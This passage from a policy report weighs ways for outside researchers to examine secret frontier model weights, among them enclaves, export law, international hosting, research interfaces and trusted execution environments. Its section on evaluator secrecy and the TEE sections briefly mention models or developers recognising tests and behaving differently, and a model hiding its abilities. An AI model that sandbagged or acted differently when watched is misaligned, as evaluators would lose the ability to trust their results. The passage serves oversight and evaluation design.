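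### Four possible sites

| Site | Who decides who enters | Who could seize material or demand evidence | Who could shut it down | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's premises | The company | American police and courts | The company | The company's |
| A US national laboratory or institute | The US government | American police and courts | The government, or the company by withdrawing its model | The company's and the government's |
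| A neutral host state | The body that runs the enclave, though the host issues visas | Local police and courts, if the body agrees; American courts, through the company | The body's members, the company or the US government | The company's, the host's, the members' and, in practice, the US government's |
| Rooms abroad connected to weights in the US | The operator, with a local partner for each room | American authorities for the weights, local ones for the terminals | The company or the US government; local authorities could close only their own room | The company's, each partner's and, in practice, the US government's |

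An enclave on the developer's premises would need the fewest agreements, and embedded evaluators already work there. But someone suing the developer could demand a visitor's notes from it, and academics have little legal protection against such demands. In 2011, US prosecutors acting for the British authorities subpoenaed Boston College for confidential interviews about the Northern Ireland conflict, and the courts ordered the college to hand over some of them.

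At a national laboratory, the government could also classify the findings. American rules let it classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and whose disclosure could damage national security. Work on a government computer meets the first condition much more easily than work at a private company. A government site also gives the AI company's secrets stronger protection, because a federal employee who leaks them commits a crime. But the site would depend on government money, and a budget dispute closed much of the US government for 43 days in autumn 2025.

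Locating the enclave in a neutral host state would put the building beyond the reach of American police, but the company that owns the model would still be in California. An American court could order it to produce or retrieve anything it controls abroad. The company could avoid this by giving up control of the enclave's copy of the model, for example by letting the host body hold the only decryption key, but few companies would do that with their most valuable asset.

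### How CERN and the IAEA deal with their hosts

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and the state that hosts it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, signed one with Switzerland in 1955 and another with France in 1965, when its site expanded across the border. Swiss officials may not enter without CERN's permission, and Swiss courts cannot hear a case against it unless it waives its immunity. But CERN accepts some outside inspection under a 2010 agreement that has French and Swiss regulators jointly oversee its radiation safety. An enclave could admit security inspectors on similar terms.

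CERN is a weaker precedent for keeping secrets, because its founding convention requires it to make its results generally available. The International Atomic Energy Agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, are a closer match. Scientists there analyse samples that inspectors collect at nuclear sites, and the agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. The agency also sends samples to laboratories in member states, under codes that hide where they came from. An enclave could not disguise the example model so easily, because a visitor could probably recognise it from its answers.

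Under the agency's 1957 agreement with Austria, Austrian officials need the director general's consent to enter the headquarters on official business. Austrian law applies inside unless it conflicts with the agency's regulations, and the agency may not shelter people from arrest. The two sides can extend the agreement to other land and buildings.

If staff at an enclave in Geneva suspected a visitor of copying part of the example model, the Swiss police would, under an agreement like these, need the director's permission to enter and to use the activity logs as evidence. The company would therefore want the agreement to oblige the director to admit police promptly after a suspected theft. It would also want visiting researchers to have no personal immunity, or the director to waive it.

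Immunity would also prevent the company from suing the enclave if careless guards let the thief out. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), which concerned workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity largely because the workers had another way to pursue their claims. An enclave could provide such an alternative by offering binding arbitration. Immunity is narrower in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over some commercial activities.

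Founding an organisation by treaty takes years, but Switzerland has a faster route. A law in force since 2008 lets it grant privileges to some bodies that are not purely intergovernmental, and in 2009 it did so for Gavi, a vaccine partnership that includes companies and foundations. An enclave run jointly by governments, universities and AI developers might qualify.

### Does American law let the weights leave?

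Host agreements do not bind the United States, which can restrict exports of American technology. Under the regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the company let the Brazilian student from the vetting example read controlled technology in a room in California, that would count as an export to Brazil. US permanent residents are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*.

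It is less clear what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to weights is "probably a technology release", but that sending prompts to a model is not, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the Bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access is not one. A visitor to an enclave falls between these cases, because she may never display the weights but could record enough activations to calculate some of them. A limit on recorded activations would therefore help the company argue that it had not released the model, though no court has ruled on this.

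A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the example model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

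ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the Bureau would normally have approved licences for 18 favoured US allies and refused them for all other countries. Switzerland and Austria were not among the 18, so an enclave in Geneva or Vienna would have faced a presumption of denial, while one on the French side of CERN's site would have had a presumption of approval. The rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the favoured countries, but a visiting academic would not have qualified.

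Older models faced fewer restrictions. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open-weight model.

The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026. It removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

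Between those dates, the government showed that it could block a model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the letter as "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The government was concerned that there might be a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

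The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation, as Lawfare explains. Harvard Law Review considered the legal basis novel and uncertain, partly because the letter cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreigners from every country. The department first exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It later withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

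As of December 2026, no published American rule specifically requires a licence to export model weights, although general restrictions on military uses and embargoed countries still apply. A company could probably send the example model to Geneva. But the government could send another letter at any time, perhaps after the enclave had spent millions of dollars on its building. A company could challenge the letter in court, but the lawsuit could easily outlast the model's useful life. The company might argue that weights are protected speech, a question that *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats as unsettled.

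The enclave would also need chips. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In Singapore, an American developer could therefore install its own machines more easily than an independent body could buy them, although an enclave that owned its machines would depend less on the developer.

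### If the weights leak abroad

Members of the World Trade Organization must protect trade secrets, so a company could sue a thief in most countries that might host an enclave. The company would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. A defendant might argue that sending them to a poorly guarded building was not reasonable, so good security would also strengthen the company's legal position.

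American law can sometimes apply to a theft abroad. Three engineers left Motorola's office in Malaysia for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took thousands of confidential documents. In 2024 a US appeals court held that Motorola could claim damages under American trade-secret law for Hytera's sales around the world, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. If a thief used the example model entirely abroad, the company might have no similar connection to the United States to rely on.

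An injunction binds the people it names, so strangers could keep sharing the file even if the company won. The contract between the company and the enclave should therefore specify who pays after a leak, up to what limit, and who has to prove that the enclave was at fault. Without a limit, a university would be unwise to sign. If the limit were very low, the company would bear nearly all the risk and have little reason to send its newest model.

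European trade-secret law also protects someone who reveals a secret to expose wrongdoing, if she acts in the public interest. This protection might help a visitor who discovered that a company had lied about a dangerous model. Relying on it would be risky, because she would have to convince a judge after publishing.

### Rooms abroad, data at home

Statistical offices have already let researchers in other countries use data without sending it abroad. The research data centre of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, in Nuremberg, holds detailed records on workers and firms. From around 2011 it opened secure access rooms at foreign universities, starting with the University of Michigan and later including Cornell and Berkeley. Researchers in these rooms use a terminal to work on a server in Germany. The host university looks after the room, and staff in Nuremberg check the results before releasing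 them.

The German centre had to negotiate with each university, but it did not have to trust any of them with a copy of the data. The International Data Access Network applies the same idea among research centres in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, so a researcher in one country can use a partner's room to work on another country's data. This reduces travel more than paperwork, because each data owner still decides whom to approve.

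For AI, this arrangement would let a researcher in Paris study the example model while the weights stayed in California. If police in Paris seized the terminal, they would find almost nothing on it. However, streaming her screen would require a connection fast enough to copy out the weights in 37 days, as calculated earlier, so the operator could no longer rely on a very slow link to protect them. It would have to make sure the connection carried only screen images. The company would also find it harder to detect a camera in the Paris room than one in its own building.

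Export law still applies to the network even if the weights stay in their home country. The June 2026 letter covered access from abroad, so it would have closed every foreign room at once. It would also have excluded foreign visitors in California, so moving the researchers to America would not have helped. European privacy regulators similarly treat remote access from another country as a transfer of data.

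The November 2026 rule added restrictions on the computing itself. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the 24 B200s proposed for an enclave would total about 864,000, or 7 per cent of the limit. This rule is therefore unlikely to stop a small enclave, though other chip controls could.

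### Proposals for an international research body

The best-known proposal for shared safety research is the AI Safety Project. It is one of four institutions described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The Project would resemble CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. It would have its own computing power and engineers, recruit leading researchers, and obtain models through agreements with developers. The US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably lead it at first, with wider membership later.

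Ho and colleagues saw model access as a serious obstacle because participants might copy the weights, imitate the model from its outputs, or learn enough about its architecture and training to build another. They suggested restricting membership, dividing up information and reviewing work internally. They also noted that research into a model's internals requires the weights but may not require the newest model.

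An older model would be a sensible choice for an international enclave's first project. The company would lose less if the model leaked, and export officials might worry less about a model that open-weight ones had already matched. Researchers could use it, like an open-weight stand-in, to answer general questions, but they would learn little about the company's latest product.

Another worry was that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how models are made and influence decisions. Ho and colleagues proposed letting company researchers hold a second post at the Project. The concern is much weaker for an enclave that people visit for three months, because visiting university researchers don't work for a developer in the first place. The company would temporarily lose only the few engineers it lent to help visitors.

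Later proposals mostly avoid asking companies for weights. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a European "CERN for AI" that would develop its own models. It could give its researchers full access to those models without anyone's permission, but training competitive models costs far more than running an enclave. RAISE, a research initiative that the European Commission launched in November 2025, pools computing power, data and talent, and does not depend on access to the internals of American companies' models.

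The United Nations General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess existing research rather than run experiments. The panel relies only on published evidence, so it cannot check a company's private claims about an unreleased model.

Government institutes have come closer to shared testing. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B. The exercise is good evidence that institutes can agree on methods. But Meta had already published the model's weights, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether a company would let several governments examine a secret model.

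Cooperation between rivals is harder still. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that research on verification and shared protocols might be suitable for cooperation. They warned that other joint work could expose sensitive information or help a rival build more capable systems. By that reasoning, American and Chinese researchers might together develop a method for confirming which model is running, then each use it at home. RUSI's June 2026 proposal is also modest, calling for shared standards on who gets access, when and how, but not for a new laboratory.

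### The case for national control

A single government can vet visitors, watch for foreign spies and prosecute a thief without negotiating with other states. It can also act more quickly than a group of states. OpenAI has trusted Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, with its weights, but no comparable case exists for an international organisation.

The history of nuclear technology shows the danger of sharing. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company founded by the British, Dutch and West German governments. He took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. Every additional partner brings more staff, contractors and security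 rules that someone has to check, although sharing did not cause the theft by itself and national programmes have had spies too.

International projects can also be slow. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in 2016, but in 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034. An enclave is much simpler to build than a fusion reactor, but even a one-year delay could outlast two versions of the example model.

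### The case for shared control

People outside the United States also face the risks of American models, and their governments have reasons to want their own evidence. A German official might doubt a favourable assessment that only American officials had seen, especially if the US government was promoting the company abroad or using its model. An assessment by scientists from ten countries would be easier to believe. The EU can demand an evaluation under its AI Act, but it would still have to settle where its experts could safely examine the weights.

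The June 2026 letter strengthens this case. RUSI argues that it showed the United States could cut off allied users from a frontier model overnight, and that such restrictions would push other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Foreign researchers in the middle of an experiment on Fable 5 would also have lost access, even if they were studying the weakness that worried the government.

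Shared control would also bring in more money, as well as researchers whom an American-only enclave would exclude. Ho and colleagues argue that safety research is a public good, which any one country or company may underfund because others get much of the benefit.

Politics can still affect an enclave whose control is shared. In November 2024, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia because of the war in Ukraine, excluding scientists who worked for most Russian institutions. The members of an AI enclave could similarly exclude a country's researchers, and a large contributor could threaten to leave over an unwelcome finding. But no single member could suppress a result as easily as a government that ran the enclave alone.

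### Separating custody from control

The case for national control is strongest for guarding the weights, and the case for shared control is strongest for choosing projects and publishing results. An enclave could assign these responsibilities to different bodies, as the Huawei centre separated ownership from direction. The newest version of the example model could stay in a guarded American facility while a panel from several countries selected projects and decided what to release. Older models, which would do less damage if leaked, could go to a neutral site where the new institution could establish a track record.

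This arrangement would suit the company better than sending its latest weights abroad, but the panel's foreign members and visitors would still depend on the US government for access. An export licence could not easily protect them in advance, because the Bureau does not normally issue licences for exports that don't need one, and it can suspend or revoke any it issues. Congress could protect foreign researchers more firmly by limiting the Commerce Department's power to exclude them from an approved enclave, for instance by requiring evidence of a specific threat and a quick hearing before a judge.

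## Could remote access or protected hardware replace the room?

A company could avoid much of the legal trouble of an international site by keeping its weights in its home country and sending only results abroad. Two technologies could make this possible. A structured research interface lets outsiders run approved white-box operations on a company's machines over a network. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a company and an evaluator run a test together without revealing their own material to each other. Both have worked in trials, but no reported trial has let outsiders study the internals of a secret model as freely as an enclave would.

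### Research interfaces

An ordinary API returns a model's answers. A research interface would also accept instructions such as "record the activations at layer 67 while the model writes these 3,000 replies, then train a probe on the recordings". Software on the company's side would check that each operation is on a permitted list, run it and return only what the company allows. In the lie-detection experiment described earlier, the researcher would receive her probe and chart, while the activations stayed on the company's machines.

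Researchers already study open models remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States runs experiments that researchers write with the NNsight software, and the German pilot at Ansbach offered a similar service. These services are strong evidence that researchers can do white-box work without visiting the building that holds the model. They provide little evidence about security, because the models' weights were already public.

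*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which the French video site Dailymotion put secret records of its algorithm's recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data. The researchers used the mock data to write code that tested whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real records, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the records, the project needed no extensive legal review.

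That study involved one question, fixed in advance, about a table of data. Steering a model takes many experiments in a row, so an interface would need pre-approved tools and a cumulative limit on released activations, like those suggested for an enclave. Researchers could then use the tools from home.

The company would also control the interface. Beers and Toner point out that in projects using this software, the owner of the data or model could refuse any research question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research they would rather refuse.

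### Evaluators have secrets too

A company that runs the interface can also watch what researchers do with it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for outside access protect the company's secrets and neglect the evaluator's. They define the problem with sets. Let *P* be what one side wants to hide and *R* what the other side needs to know. A mutual privacy problem exists when

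*P*(company) ∩ *R*(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and *P*(evaluator) ∩ *R*(company) ≠ ∅.

An evaluator may need activations that a company wants to hide, while the company wants to read her code to make sure she isn't stealing the model.

Evaluators have good reason to hide their test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability they measure, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous to share. Evaluators may also want to hide how they score the answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software used signs such as steering wheel position and speed to recognise an official test. An AI developer might not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place.

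The same objection applies to an enclave on a developer's premises, because staff who inspect a visitor's code, keep the activity logs and check her results would learn a great deal about her methods. Embedded evaluators who use company devices face a similar problem. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see both sides' material, which is roughly the role of an independent enclave operator. They acknowledge that companies may not want to give up that much control.

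Hiding evaluators' methods from the company can make an audit less effective. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company could offer more access and information instead, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what its staff already know. Secrecy matters most for government testers who reuse the same questions on each new model, and less for academics who will publish their methods anyway.

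### How a TEE protects both sides

A TEE could replace the intermediary with hardware. The process has four steps.

The first is isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the computer's operating system cannot read the protected memory, and that the hardware disables tools for monitoring the program as it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) adds that the chip encrypts this memory with a key that it creates when the TEE starts and destroys when the TEE stops. An administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

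The next step is attestation, a signed report of which software the TEE is running. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from it to sign fingerprints of the software as each layer loads. The evaluator sends a new random number for the chip to include, so nobody can reuse an old report. She compares the fingerprints with the ones she expects. To know which source code a fingerprint corresponds to, she or someone she trusts has to build the software from that code and get an identical file. Huawei's engineers needed years to make that possible for phone equipment.

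The two sides then approve the code, and the TEE will run nothing else. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in her encrypted questions. But the code may also contain secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out. But hidden arithmetic could make a model respond differently to questions that look like a test, so the list does more to keep the evaluator's questions secret than to make her conclusions reliable.

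Finally, the TEE releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients, erases everything else and shuts down. People still have to decide beforehand which results are safe, because the TEE will release whatever they approve, even activations that reveal the weights.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested this process with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied questions and the code to run them. The process was meant to hide the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, but Anthropic could read the evaluation code and the institute could see the model's architecture.

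Neither side risked a real secret, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The example model is more than 600 times larger than the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights.

Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the TEE. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or 4 per cent. People therefore caused most of the delay, though these times are a poor guide to how long a large evaluation would take. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class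 AI model* that the trial had not reached its central milestone, because the two organisations had not used the system to protect confidential material.

Google went further in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model small enough to run on one 80-gigabyte H100. The nonprofit AVERI tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The setup hid the model's weights from the evaluators and their questions from Google.

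The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Its engineers could not rewrite all the model's code to use only public operations, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the TEE's operating system from its source.

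Accounts differ on how much the trial improved on contracts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that contracts and promises not to log questions had "long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues warn that questions could still leak into training by accident under such arrangements, and cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. The trial shows that a large developer will put a commercial model in a TEE for an outside test, but the evaluators studied only the model's answers, not its internals.

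### White-box research in a TEE

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried to extend TEEs to a model's internals. In 2025 it proposed giving evaluators controlled access to more than a model's inputs and outputs, with protected hardware, supervised visits and confidentiality agreements to limit the risk. Its detailed design would let evaluators record activations, steer the model, compute gradients for its inputs and see which groups of weights it uses for each token. Separate controls would restrict and monitor what information leaves. These operations would be enough for much of the research that justifies an enclave.

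In 2026 Pour Demain tested the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs and an interpretability library from the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the test. Its publisher, Tinfoil, sells the TEE service that Pour Demain used, so it has a commercial interest in a good result.

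The trusted execution environment (TEE) increased running time by 33 to 38 per cent with the interpretability tools attached, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use. Normally, the main processor records the instructions for producing one token and has the GPU replay them. The interpretability library has to stop at each layer to copy activations, so the processor sends instructions one at a time, and encryption slows each exchange.

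The tools added more delay than the TEE did. In one set of measurements, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tools alone and 2.168 seconds with the TEE as well. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of this time by replaying the layers that researchers aren't recording. At the rental prices quoted earlier, a third more machine time on 16 B300s would add about $40,000 to a month of constant use, a modest cost for a project of this size.

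GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so no company had to decide whether the controls were good enough to protect its secrets. The example model would also be harder to fit than GLM-5.1. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes protected computing on up to eight linked B200s or B300s. Eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is enough to load the example model but well below the 3.4 terabytes suggested earlier for running it. Storing each weight in one byte would reduce the requirement to about 1.7 terabytes, but the researcher would then be studying a version of the model with rounded weights. For larger models, Trask and colleagues see protected clusters of many machines as the next milestone.

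### What TEEs cannot guarantee

A TEE requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's signing keys leaked, an attacker could forge attestations. Researchers have also repeatedly found weaknesses in TEEs, including ways to infer secrets from a chip's behaviour and to attack it physically. Manufacturers can fix some of these, and attestation lets users reject versions with known flaws, but it doesn't protect them from flaws nobody has reported. In a cluster, attackers may also be able to learn something about the model from the timing of messages between chips.

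Running the same test in trusted execution environments (TEEs) from several manufacturers is only a partial solution. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluator can then choose which attestation to trust. But every TEE holds the secret material, so breaking one is enough to leak it.

Attestation also proves only which model ran in the test, so the company could still sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the fingerprints of the model and the test alongside the result, and running the public service in a TEE as well so that customers could check that it used the same model. If the company wanted to round the weights, it could do so in a TEE, which would certify that the smaller file came from the original. These steps would provide the reliable fingerprint from public servers that the source-code comparison lacked.

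The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Most of the gap came from the TEE's lack of a GPU, since similar processors without a TEE ran at only 2.04. The results from Google and Pour Demain suggest that newer hardware has mostly removed this obstacle for one test. A company would still have to move its entire public service into TEEs to give customers the same proof.

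### How the four methods compare

No study has compared the enclave, the research interface, the TEE and embedded staff directly, so this table is a judgement based on the trials and proposals.

| | Enclave | Research interface | TEE | Embedded staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to improvise | High, unless staff must approve every program | Medium, within the permitted operations | Low so far, because both sides approve code in advance | High for questions and documents; access to internals depends on the company |
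| Protection of weights | Strong, through guards and a very slow connection out | Medium, because many queries together may reveal weights | Strong, if the hardware has no exploitable flaw | No better than the company's own security |
| Protection of the evaluator's methods | Strong with an independent operator, weak with the developer | Weak, because the company can see every request | Strongest, if she can hide her code as well as her questions | Weak on the company's devices |
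| Cost | High, mainly for the building, guards and escorts | High to develop, low for each extra user | Moderate, mainly for code review and legal work | Low for equipment, high in experts' time |
| Researchers served | Perhaps 20 at a time | Potentially hundreds | Many, though each new test needs agreement | A handful |

For a fixed set of secret questions, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is already a better choice than the room. It protects the evaluator from the developer, which a room run by the developer cannot do, and nobody has to travel. A good research interface would also serve most people who want to train probes or try standard steering methods. The enclave's main advantage is that researchers can improvise. Embedded staff can investigate how the developer makes decisions, which is not possible with any of the technical methods.

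### Combining them

An enclave's computers could also use TEEs. Guards would make it much harder to tamper with the chips, and the researcher could use attestation to check which weights she was studying without trusting the staff who installed them. If she found that the example model hid its abilities, the company could not plausibly claim that she had tested the wrong version.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND strongly recommends trusted execution environments (TEEs) at security levels SL4 and SL5, and that the code inside them should be fixed, audited and signed in advance. Preparing code this way could bring back the delays that an enclave should avoid. Schnabl and colleagues suggest avoiding part of this problem by running the evaluator's code in a sandbox, where it cannot alter the attestation. An enclave could let visitors change their code freely in such a sandbox.

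Future chips could extend these checks to training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a developer ran particular automated tests at regular intervals while training a model. An enclave's researchers could use records of these tests to choose which checkpoints to examine.

The methods could also work in sequence. A researcher might develop her probe on an open model, test it on the example model through an interface, and visit the enclave only if she had a question left that she could not answer with the permitted operations. If three-quarters of projects ended before that stage, an enclave with 20 places could support a programme of 80 projects.
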